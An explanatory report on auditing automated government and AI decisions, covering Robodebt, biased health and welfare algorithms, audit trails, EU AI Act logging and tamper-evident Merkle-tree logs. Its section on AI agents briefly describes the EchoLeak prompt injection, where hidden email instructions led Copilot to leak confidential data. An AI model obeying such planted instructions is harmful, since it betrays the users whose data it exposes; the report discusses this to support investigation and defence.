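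She can also look for changes to a file that should affect the decision but don't. Two made-up files would have been enough to expose this fault in Robodebt's averaging. In the first, as in the earlier example, a person earns A$13,000 in the half-year when they aren't on benefits, and owes nothing. In the second, they earn it while on benefits and declare none of it, so they owe a good deal. Averaging produces the same debt in both cases.

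### A fault that no single file contained

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two colleagues published a study of one widely used product. A large academic hospital had given them records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with the software's scores, inputs and objective. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol the others above the 55th.

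Race wasn't an input, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the prediction. The algorithm also predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

But the software predicted costs, and the hospital was using it to find people who needed care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had poorer access to care and received worse care. Black patients were therefore sicker on average than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing that gap in a simulation raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

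A doctor reading one file would have seen a reasonable forecast of that patient's bills. Doctors did review patients before enrolling them, but this helped very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions of the algorithm on the same records and changed only what each one predicted, an experiment nobody can run on doctors. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

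New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that they wanted Optum, the UnitedHealth company that made the software, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study. That December, Mullainathan wrote that both the researchers and the manufacturer had built a prototype without the bias, and that many health systems had accepted the researchers' offer of free help.

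This is about as strong a case for the view as one could find, but it depended on a hospital willing to share its data. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers usually have to study such products from the outside, so they can document a disparity but only guess at its cause.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a program called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. In January 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for its code and documents. The newsroom had spent two years pursuing the equivalent material for another city's system, as its *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* recounts, but Amsterdam handed everything over at once. The city had tried hard to build a fair system and, at that point, believed it had succeeded.

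The city couldn't legally share data on real applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists therefore sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. MIT Technology Review published the results in June 2025 in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geige, 2025).

Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, none of which was nationality or gender, so changing an applicant's nationality would have shown nothing, as with the health-care software. The journalists instead compared error rates between groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version.

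| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing to justify investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the last. Where the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, because an unjustified investigation can be distressing. That choice was defensible, but the city could not have made it from the data alone.

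The city reweighted its training examples, and most of the bias against people with a migration background disappeared. But when it used the new version on real applications from June to August 2023, Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, when the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better at finding problem applications than the old process. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. The entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the system as out of use.

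So outsiders could follow the bias from one version to the next, which would be very hard to do with a department of caseworkers, but they couldn't fully explain why the bias reversed. Mullainathan's claim that biased software is easier to fix looks weaker here than it did for the hospitals. This is perhaps because Amsterdam had trained Smart Check on its own past investigations, and it admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, which fits the pilot.

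Amsterdam had also measured its human process, which wrongly investigated women more often than men. Human decisions can therefore be examined too, if someone records how they turned out. But software let the city test a version on old applications, without affecting the applicants, before deciding whether to use it.

### What a rerun requires

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. One necessary safeguard is to keep the exact version of the algorithm, its inputs and its training data. Many firms don't keep these records, especially in web search and online advertising, where the volume of data is enormous. Kleinberg and colleagues think the cost of keeping them could be reasonable. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, American law required firms to record every transaction in a swaps market of $400 trillion.

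Even a well-intentioned government may not keep everything needed to reproduce its analysis. When Amsterdam reran its own analysis for the journalists, it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted version also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though Lighthouse Reports judged the results substantively the same.

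The examiner also needs permission to run the software. How much access examiners should have is a separate dispute, but courts have disagreed about how much secrecy the people affected must accept. Coglianese and Lehr describe a Wisconsin defendant who objected that a private firm kept the formula behind his risk score secret. The state's supreme court found it sufficient that he could check the answers and records used to produce the score. In Houston, teachers challenged secret software that rated their work, and a federal judge let their claim proceed because they had no way to verify their scores.

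Finally, the same input has to give the same output. The agency's income check meets this condition because it only compares two numbers. Language models often don't. A language model writes text in small pieces, calculating a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks one partly at random. An agency using one to assess claims might get a refusal on Monday and an approval on Tuesday from an identical file.

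Operators can make the software always choose the most probable piece of text, but its answers can still vary. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. On a shared server, the number of other requests in progress can change the order of the sums inside the model. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Engineers can keep the order of the sums constant, but this usually makes the software slower.

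An examiner can still change one input and compare the results, but she needs many more runs. Suppose the model refuses one version of a file 30% of the time and the altered version 35% of the time. With 100 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. With 2,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the gap is fairly clear. She would then know how the model tends to treat such files, but she still couldn't reproduce the run that refused the household unless somebody had saved it.

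The model itself may also have changed. Many organisations use a language model that runs on the supplier's computers and never hold a copy. The supplier can update the model, or the hidden instructions and filters around it, without changing the model's name. Sending old requests again might reveal a large change, but a small one would be hard to tell from random variation. An agency can ask for a fixed, dated version in its contract, which helps as long as the supplier keeps that version running.

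### Cheaper checking

AI may also reduce the cost of checking other people's decisions. United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe*, a September 2026 article by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, gives the example of a used car. A seller could once hide an accident unless the buyer paid for an inspection. Software can now compare service histories, insurance records and sensor readings, and find inconsistencies that an inspector might miss. Marwala expects continuous checking to take over some of the annual audit's work.

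An outside body could compare every refusal by the benefits office with employers' payroll records each night and list the claims in which the job had already ended, which no audit office could afford to do by hand. The outside body would need both sets of records, though, and at present cheap checking mostly helps whoever already holds the data. Robodebt, for example, was a cheap way for the government to check people receiving benefits. Marwala also expects the problem of many hands to get worse as AI systems make more of the decisions.

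## The view that a full record makes later review possible

A human official can't repeat a decision under identical conditions, so courts that review officials rely mostly on records made at the time. Some lawyers and computer scientists want software to leave similar records. They argue that if an agency records enough while it is deciding, a reviewer can reconstruct the decision later, even if the supplier has replaced the software or the model gives different answers to the same input.

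### Citron's audit trails

The American law professor Danielle Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, examined the software that states had bought to decide claims for benefits such as food stamps and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Colorado's system had apparently applied unlawful income limits to breast cancer patients, and its questions for food stamp applicants included "Are you a beggar?" Citron requested the system's rule tables and the notes behind them, but she received only corrections to the tables. The programmers seemed to have kept no notes.

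An applicant might speak to several workers, each of whom interpreted the answers and typed in a conclusion. The system also failed to keep the details of each case or the workers' names. On appeal, a hearing officer was supposed to consider the claim afresh, but had only the conclusions to work from.

Since a Supreme Court decision in 1943, American courts have judged an agency on the reasons it had when it acted, not on better ones it thought of later. An agency that uses software to make decisions therefore can't rely on explanations its programmers give after someone has sued.

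Citron proposed that every automated decision system should generate an audit trail. The trail would contain the facts of the case, who recorded them and how that person assessed them, and the rule that the software actually applied in each small decision leading to the outcome. She wanted the trail to be mandatory because a contractor might otherwise leave it out to save money. The feature would cost something to build but very little to run for each case.

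She also hoped that a trail would make hearing officers less inclined to assume that the computer was right. That seems less certain, because a printout listing forty rules might make a tired officer more critical or might just impress them.

An audit trail would not fix one of the problems she describes. If a form has no box for "this job has ended", the applicant can't enter it, and the trail will contain only answers to the questions on the form. Still, the basic complaint held up twelve years later, when *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) gave missing audit trails as a reason people had found these benefit decisions so hard to challenge.

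### Reviewing the process

English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, supports the same demand for a full record in a different way. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) points out that a judge reviewing an official's decision mostly examines whether the official made it properly, rather than whether it was right. The judge checks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, and didn't leave the decision to somebody else. English law doesn't even impose a general duty to give reasons.

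This approach suits software, because a judge can ask most of these questions without understanding how a model works. To find out whether it used irrelevant facts, she can check who chose its inputs, what data it was trained on, and what went in and came out on the day of the decision. In the household's case, she wouldn't need to know anything about the program to see that the agency had relied on an inaccurate income figure, as long as somebody had kept the figure and the dates it covered.

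Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if its people and machines leave enough records for someone else to assess it. They think research on explaining models has drawn attention away from problems that start elsewhere, such as in the choice of a system's purpose. They also describe "unwitting opacity", in which people fail to record the human side of a process because it doesn't occur to them that anyone will need those records.

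They divide the process into four stages. The last column below applies these to the benefits agency.

| Stage | Steps | What the agency might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why it wanted an automatic income check; the contract, including any right to inspect the supplier |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Why it treats the tax figure as current income; test results for claims where a job had ended |
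| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The figures compared; what the caseworker saw and did; the letter; what happened to the household afterwards |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who has audited the check and what they found; what the agency has released, and to whom |

When people use the system, the agency has to record what they actually do, since this often differs from the manual. But Cobbe and colleagues don't want it to record everything. They say the information should be accurate, in proportion to the need, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people likely to ask for it.

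An agency can follow a proper procedure and still reach the wrong answer, and this kind of review largely does not correct such errors. The household can also appeal to a tribunal, which can examine the answer itself and would need much the same record.

Kroll (2021) came to a similar position from computer science in *Outlining Traceability*. Traceability, a principle in AI policies around the world, requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. The purpose is easy to overlook. A log could show that the software compared two numbers correctly without showing why anyone thought the comparison was a good test of a household's income.

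### What goes into the trail

These proposals leave much for the agency to work out. Ojewale and colleagues give more detail for systems built on language models, specifying the events to record at each stage.

- Pretraining, if the organisation trains its own model: where the data came from, how staff filtered it, who approved the training run, and any exceptions they made for particular sources.
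- Selection: the exact model and version, where the organisation got it, the licence restrictions, the intended and excluded uses, and who is responsible for the project.
- Adaptation and evaluation: the data used for any further training, the prompts and other settings, the tests and their known limits, and who declared the system ready.
- Deployment: which version went live, where and when, with what settings, and who could change it or withdraw it.
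- Monitoring: how much people use the system, the results of regular checks, and what staff did about complaints and incidents.

Prompts belong on this list because a new paragraph of instructions can change decisions even if the model stays the same. Monitoring has to cover the users too. In one hypothetical case, software drafts doctors' notes after each visit, and some patients then miss follow-up on abnormal test results. Investigators would want to know how often doctors had accepted the draft with hardly any edits, and they couldn't learn that from a log of the model alone.

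Human decisions have their own entries. An approval entry records the person responsible, the reason, the scope and any conditions, such as use in one region only. A waiver entry records the same details when somebody sets aside a normal safeguard, along with how long or how widely the exception applies. Organisations can also enter formal statements, for example that they have a licence for their data. Ojewale and colleagues call these attestations, although no independent examiner makes them.

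Waivers are probably the most useful entries to an outsider, and the ones managers would least like to write. A stricter version of the format could help a little, for instance by requiring an approval entry before any entry showing that a system went live.

Records also have to connect across organisations, since the agency's supplier may refuse to hand over its own. The proposed solution is a signed pointer from the supplier, which the agency stores with its own records. The pointer contains the location and number of an entry in the supplier's trail, along with a few facts that are safe to share, such as the software version. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does. A tribunal can then confirm that both organisations are referring to the same version, and knows which entry to request from the supplier.

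Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small free program to show that keeping a full record is practical. It records training runs, requests to the model and approvals that managers type in, and developers can add it to common tools with a few lines of code. But the program is a demonstration, and nobody has yet shown that such audit trails lead to better reviews in a working bank or hospital. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether having a trail changes how people behave, and they accept that a trail gives the order of events without proving that one caused another.

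Robodebt offers some indirect support for this view. Government lawyers' advice from 2014 was still in the files, so the Royal Commission could establish in 2023 that they had doubted the scheme. But the review came much later than the people with wrong debts needed it.

### One refusal, field by field

The table below is a complete record of the household's refusal. It uses the core fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose, with the "details" field divided into its parts. All the entries are invented.

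| Field | Entry | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | R-88213 | Which decision is this? |
| Time | 17 April 2026, 10:42:07 | When did the agency make it? |
| System | Income check, live service | Did software take part? |
| Actor | Caseworker 2291 | Who approved the result? |
| Event type | Refusal | What did the agency decide? |
| Model or rule version | Income check 4.2 | Which rules were in force? |
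| Dataset | Tax office file of 2 April 2026 | Where did the outside figure come from? |
| Deployment | All regions, since 9 March 2026 | Who else may have the same problem? |
| Details: declared income | €400 a month, for March 2026 | What did the household report? |
| Details: tax figure | €1,500 a month, average for October 2025 to March 2026 | What did the software compare it with? |
| Details: rule applied | Refuse if the tax figure is over 10% higher | Why did the claim fail? |
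| Details: enquiries | None | Did anyone ask the employer? |
| Details: human review | Opened 10:41:49, approved 10:42:07, no note | How much did the caseworker add? |
| Details: approval | A-311: head of claims approved version 4.2 on 6 March, provided that staff check by hand any claim where a job ended in the past six months | Who authorised the software, and on what conditions? |
| Details: waiver | W-93: deputy director suspended the hand checks until 30 June because of a backlog | Had anyone set aside a safeguard? |
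| Details: supplier | Signed pointer to the supplier's test entry T-1907 | Where is the evidence of testing? |
| Details: notice | Letter 14, posted 17 April, appeal by 18 May | What did the household learn, and what can it do? |
| Hashes and signature | Codes linking this entry to the previous one | Has anyone altered the entry? |

A tribunal would probably notice first that the two incomes cover different periods. The old job paid €2,200 a month and ended in December. Three months of those wages, averaged over six months, come to €1,100. Adding the household's €400 gives the tax office's figure of €1,500.

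The tribunal learns from the waiver in the record that someone more senior had suspended the check that would have caught the mistake. Without that entry, it might have blamed the caseworker, who spent 18 seconds on the claim, for carelessness and corrected only this one refusal. The agency could then have gone on refusing similar claims until the end of June.

The record doesn't contain the date the job ended, because the agency never asked for it. The household would have to prove that itself, perhaps with a final payslip. If a language model had assessed the claim, the record would also need the full prompt, the settings and the model's answer, since running the model again might produce a different answer.

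### When an AI agent takes the steps

An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as reading emails and changing files, without a person approving each one. A record of its final answer may therefore omit most of what it did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued early on for logging agents' activity, and noted that investigators might need to combine several logs if one agent continued another's work.

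In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from air accident investigation. An incident may stem from how a developer trained or built the agent, from the agent's surroundings (such as a hostile instruction on a web page), or from the agent's mishandling of information (such as overlooking an error message). Investigators need information that lets them tell these causes apart.

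- Activity logs: the developer's and user's instructions, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its answers and actions, and what passed through the software around it.
- System documents and access: the exact version and settings, a history of changes and, in serious cases, access to the model so that investigators can re-enact the incident.
- Tool information: which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, how it gained access to them, and their state before, during and after. If it was shopping online, that includes the contents of the basket.

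Every incident report would include some of this information, such as the version and a description of the tools. Developers and deployers would keep the more sensitive material, including complete logs, and give it to investigators on request.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why public information isn't enough. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults might need different repairs. The model's written reasoning could help distinguish them, although it doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its output.

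Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. Agents that help with financial decisions or can spend a user's money might justify a longer initial period.

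Investigators also need to know who gave the agent its task. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an agent may faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a user whose identity and permissions are valid. The log of its actions could then look normal throughout.

Even a complete sequence of steps may not reveal which one caused the harm. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which an investigator can change one step and rerun the rest with the same random choices. Most commercial monitoring tools already let an investigator put the steps in order, but a replay requires much more. A replay is also limited in practice, because if the changed step leads the agent to a web page it never visited the first time, nobody has a record of what the page contained that day.

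Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 divides the work of record-keeping between companies. Developers of agents should log inputs, each use of a tool and its result, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They should also let users see what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the combined trail coherent.

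The Singapore guidance also recommends that each agent have a verifiable identity, so that a reviewer can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. This is difficult because some systems create agents for a single task and delete them soon afterwards. None of the guidance is binding.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some logging for "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

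Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring how it operates in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those records must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

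Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

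A national authority can obtain the provider's logs under Article 21 if it gives reasons for its request. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. The household has no right to demand the logs, but Article 86 entitles it to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It can also use data protection law to ask for its own personal data, which may include parts of the log.

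Six months is a short time to keep logs for later review. The household's log from April could be deleted by late October, possibly before a tribunal hears the appeal, unless the agency accepts that benefit claims need a longer period. But providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A late reviewer may therefore find a thorough description of how the system was supposed to work but no record of what it did in a particular household's case.

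The household may not have even that protection. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. An income check that compares two numbers probably falls outside it, as Robodebt's averaging probably would have. Citron's proposal does cover such rule-based systems, because most of the systems she studied were of this kind.

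*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that, where the Act does apply, providers can choose how detailed the logs are, and the Act does not require the replays described above. An engineering guide, *Record-Keeping*, suggests logging each output, recording training experiments and numbering dataset versions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* objects that logs of system events miss failures in how people and AI share the work, such as confusion over who was supposed to check a result.

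None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts.

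Systems already in use by those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. However, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A technical standard is supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been writing one on logging by AI systems, numbered 24970. In 2025 it was still a draft for national bodies to vote and comment on. The slow progress of standards in general was one of the European Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. Once the Commission formally recognises a European version, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act.

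### Storage, privacy and erasure

An obvious objection to keeping a full record is that it would be expensive and intrusive. The expense depends heavily on the system. The refusal record above takes up about two kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. An agent that saves 200 screenshots of half a megabyte each produces 100 megabytes per task, or 100 terabytes over a million tasks. A reviewer also has to find the relevant part of the record, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that a reviewer can fail as badly with too much information as with too little. They recommend deciding in advance who is likely to review the decision and recording what those people would need.

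Privacy is harder to protect. A detailed trail of benefit decisions describes the finances of people who are often vulnerable, and police or intelligence agencies may take an interest in it. It also describes the staff, and a manager could easily turn the 18 seconds in the caseworker's entry into a speed target. Ojewale and colleagues say that logs shouldn't become an excuse for watching workers or users. They would keep hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, store the full text separately where fewer people can open it, and log every export of any part of the trail.

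Separate storage also helps with erasure. If each entry in a trail depends on the one before, deleting a household's details from the middle would look like tampering. An agency can avoid this by putting only a hash of the details in the trail and keeping the details in the other store, where it can delete them. But a hash of a simple fact is easy to reverse. There are only ten million possible incomes between €0 and €99,999.99, and an ordinary computer can calculate the hash of each one within minutes and see which matches. The agency therefore needs to mix a secret random number into each hash, and delete that number along with the details.

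European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, but an organisation can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, carry out a public task or deal with legal claims. A benefits agency could therefore usually refuse to delete the record of a recent decision, and refusing would often help the household. If the agency deleted the data at the household's request in late April, and the household decided to appeal in early May, it would no longer have the tax figure and its dates, which were the easiest way to prove the mistake.

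## The view that outsiders must be able to check a record without trusting its keeper

The household's refusal record contains the waiver that suspended hand checks. The agency has months to delete that waiver before a tribunal asks for the record. It could also change the caseworker's recorded time from 18 seconds to four minutes, which would look better. Because the agency wrote the record and keeps it, the tribunal probably wouldn't notice either change.

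Computer scientists have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s. They usually propose that the keeper regularly give outsiders a short code calculated from the record. Anyone with the code can later check what the keeper hands over without having to trust the keeper. These methods are reliable and need few resources, but they prove less than people sometimes assume.

### Hashes and chains

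A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Once the agency has published the hash of a record, it can't substitute a different record without the hashes differing.

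In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose 5,000 refusals are recorded after the household's. If an official deletes the waiver, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The official can correct the next entry, but that changes its hash too, so all 5,000 later entries have to be corrected.

A computer could make all those corrections in about a second, so a chain that never leaves the agency's computers does little to protect an outsider from the agency. It becomes useful when someone outside holds a later hash. If the audit office received the latest hash on 30 April, the agency can't change any earlier record without creating a mismatch with the 32-byte hash in the audit office's files.

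But to check one refusal against that hash, the audit office would have to work through every later entry up to 30 April. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids most of this work.

### A tree of eight refusals

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. The first row of the table contains invented hashes for eight refusals, and each later row combines neighbouring pairs from the row above.

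| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Eight refusals | 12, 45, 83, 27, 60, 31, 94, 59 |
| Pairs | 51, 38, 97, 95 |
| Fours | 19, 56 |
| Root | 49 |

The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which becomes 51. The agency signs the final number, called the root, and publishes it.

The household's refusal is the sixth, with the hash 31. To prove that it is in the tree, the agency supplies three other numbers: 60, 95 and 19. The household's adviser, or more likely a program, then calculates:

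- 60 and 31 give 97.
- 97 and 95 give 56.
- 19 and 56 give 49, the published root.

If the agency had altered the refusal so that its hash became 32, the same steps would have produced 96. The adviser learns nothing about the other seven households except a few hashes.

The second kind of proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose yesterday's log held only the first six refusals and its root was 36. The agency supplies 19, 97 and 95. An outsider combines 19 and 97 to get yesterday's root, 36. They then combine 97 and 95 to get 56, and 19 and 56 to get today's root, 49. The numbers 19 and 97 cover all six of yesterday's refusals and go into both roots, so the agency can't have changed or removed any of the six overnight.

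It's easy to cheat with the toy function, because many other numbers also lead to 49. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find another input that gives the same result. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) defines a tree of this kind for public logs. The hash calculation for a single entry differs slightly from the one for a pair, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

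These proofs stay short because each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A million entries need 20 levels, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular refusal therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, compared with about two gigabytes for the full log.

### Two logs for two audiences

An agency could still keep two trees, one with the waiver and one without, and show the second to the tribunal. Each tree would have a valid signed root, and every proof would work. Engineers call this a split view. Nobody can detect it by examining only one of the trees.

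If a log's operator maintains parallel versions, people can detect it by comparing signed roots. Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who checked a log to exchange the latest signed roots, a practice they called gossip. Two conflicting signed roots prove misbehaviour, because the operator can't deny its own signature. But detection depends on people making the comparison. Kong (2026), in *CTng*, still describes the public logs of website certificates as vulnerable to an operator who maintains parallel versions.

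In newer systems, outside organisations called witnesses do this job. Transparency.dev, a site about such logs, describes them as safeguards against split views. A witness stores the last root it saw from a log and adds its signature to a new root only if it receives valid proof that the new root extends the old one. Users reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

The number of signatures users require affects how many witnesses must cheat for the agency to maintain two versions of the record. Suppose there are five witnesses and users require four signatures. The agency then needs four witnesses to sign each version. Any two groups of four out of five share at least three members, so at least three witnesses would have to cheat by signing both. If users required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough, and if they required two, the agency could deceive users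 without any witness cheating.

Witnesses don't check whether the entries are right, so they would sign a root even if it covered a thousand wrongful refusals. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* argues that checking the entries in a log matters as much as logging them, and that the checker must understand them. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for encrypted messaging, relies on users to look up the encryption keys listed under their own accounts and notice any that aren't theirs. In the benefits office, the household would be the obvious checker, since it knows when the job ended.

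### Certificate Transparency

The best working precedent comes from website security. A browser relies on a digital certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and any authority the browser trusts can issue one for any site. Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, compares this arrangement to "a castle with 150 doors".

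In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, forged a certificate for Google's sites, and used it to impersonate Gmail to people in Iran. Google caught the forgery because its browser was already programmed with which certificates to expect from Google's own sites, but that method would be hard to extend to the whole web. In 2013 a team at Google developed Certificate Transparency, which works roughly as follows.

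1. The authority submits each new certificate to public logs, each of which is a Merkle tree.
2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp. In the original design, this is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
3. The website sends the timestamps to the browser along with the certificate. The main browsers reject certificates that don't meet their logging rules.
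4. Monitors read the logs, check that nobody has removed anything, and look for certificates that a site's owner never requested.

A forger therefore has to choose between a certificate that browsers reject and one that anyone can find. The log doesn't prevent the forgery, and Laurie and colleagues point out that the site's owner may not be checking it. But the system has worked on a large scale, and by April 2025 the logs had accepted more than 17 billion certificates, according to Cloudflare.

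Running a log is difficult, and at that time only six organisations did it. A single bit changed by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray has been enough to disqualify a log, and operators have repeatedly missed the 24-hour deadline. Cloudflare's own logs had a long outage in November 2023, when their data centre lost power. These failures involved no dishonesty, so an outsider who finds a gap in an agency's log shouldn't assume someone is hiding something.

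Logs were also expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the cloud costs of the logs at Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, at close to a million dollars a year. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. It scheduled its logs of the original type to shut down on 28 February 2026 and moved to a design that stores the tree as ordinary files. The new logs add a certificate before they return the timestamp, so the operator no longer has to meet a 24-hour deadline for adding it. Feisty Duck, a publisher of security news, puts the cost of running the first log of this type at about $10,000 a year, and smaller operators have begun to join.

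A third design would change how authorities issue certificates so that they can't issue one without logging it. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, which are meant mainly to protect websites from quantum computers without slowing connections down. The authority signs one root that may cover millions of certificates, and each site sends the browser a short proof that its own certificate is in the tree.

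In September, Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026) reported that Cloudflare planned to start issuing these certificates in the first quarter of 2027. A Russian news item from 4 December, *Cloudflare ускоряет переход на постквантовую защиту интернета* (2026), reported that the company had started issuing them ahead of schedule.

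### Proving that an agency followed a secret rule

Certificates are public, but agencies keep some of their decision rules secret, sometimes for good reasons. If a tax authority published the signs it looks for in a suspicious return, evaders would avoid them. An outsider may still want to know that the authority fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before it starts using version 4.2 of its income check, the benefits agency combines the text of the rule with a long random number and publishes a hash of the result. The hash reveals nothing useful about the rule. If a court later orders the agency to disclose the rule and the random number, the court can recalculate the hash. A match proves that the agency hasn't rewritten the rule since it published the hash. If the hashes don't match, or the agency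 claims to have lost the number, the court knows that something is wrong but not what. It could then infer that the original rule would have hurt the agency's case, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

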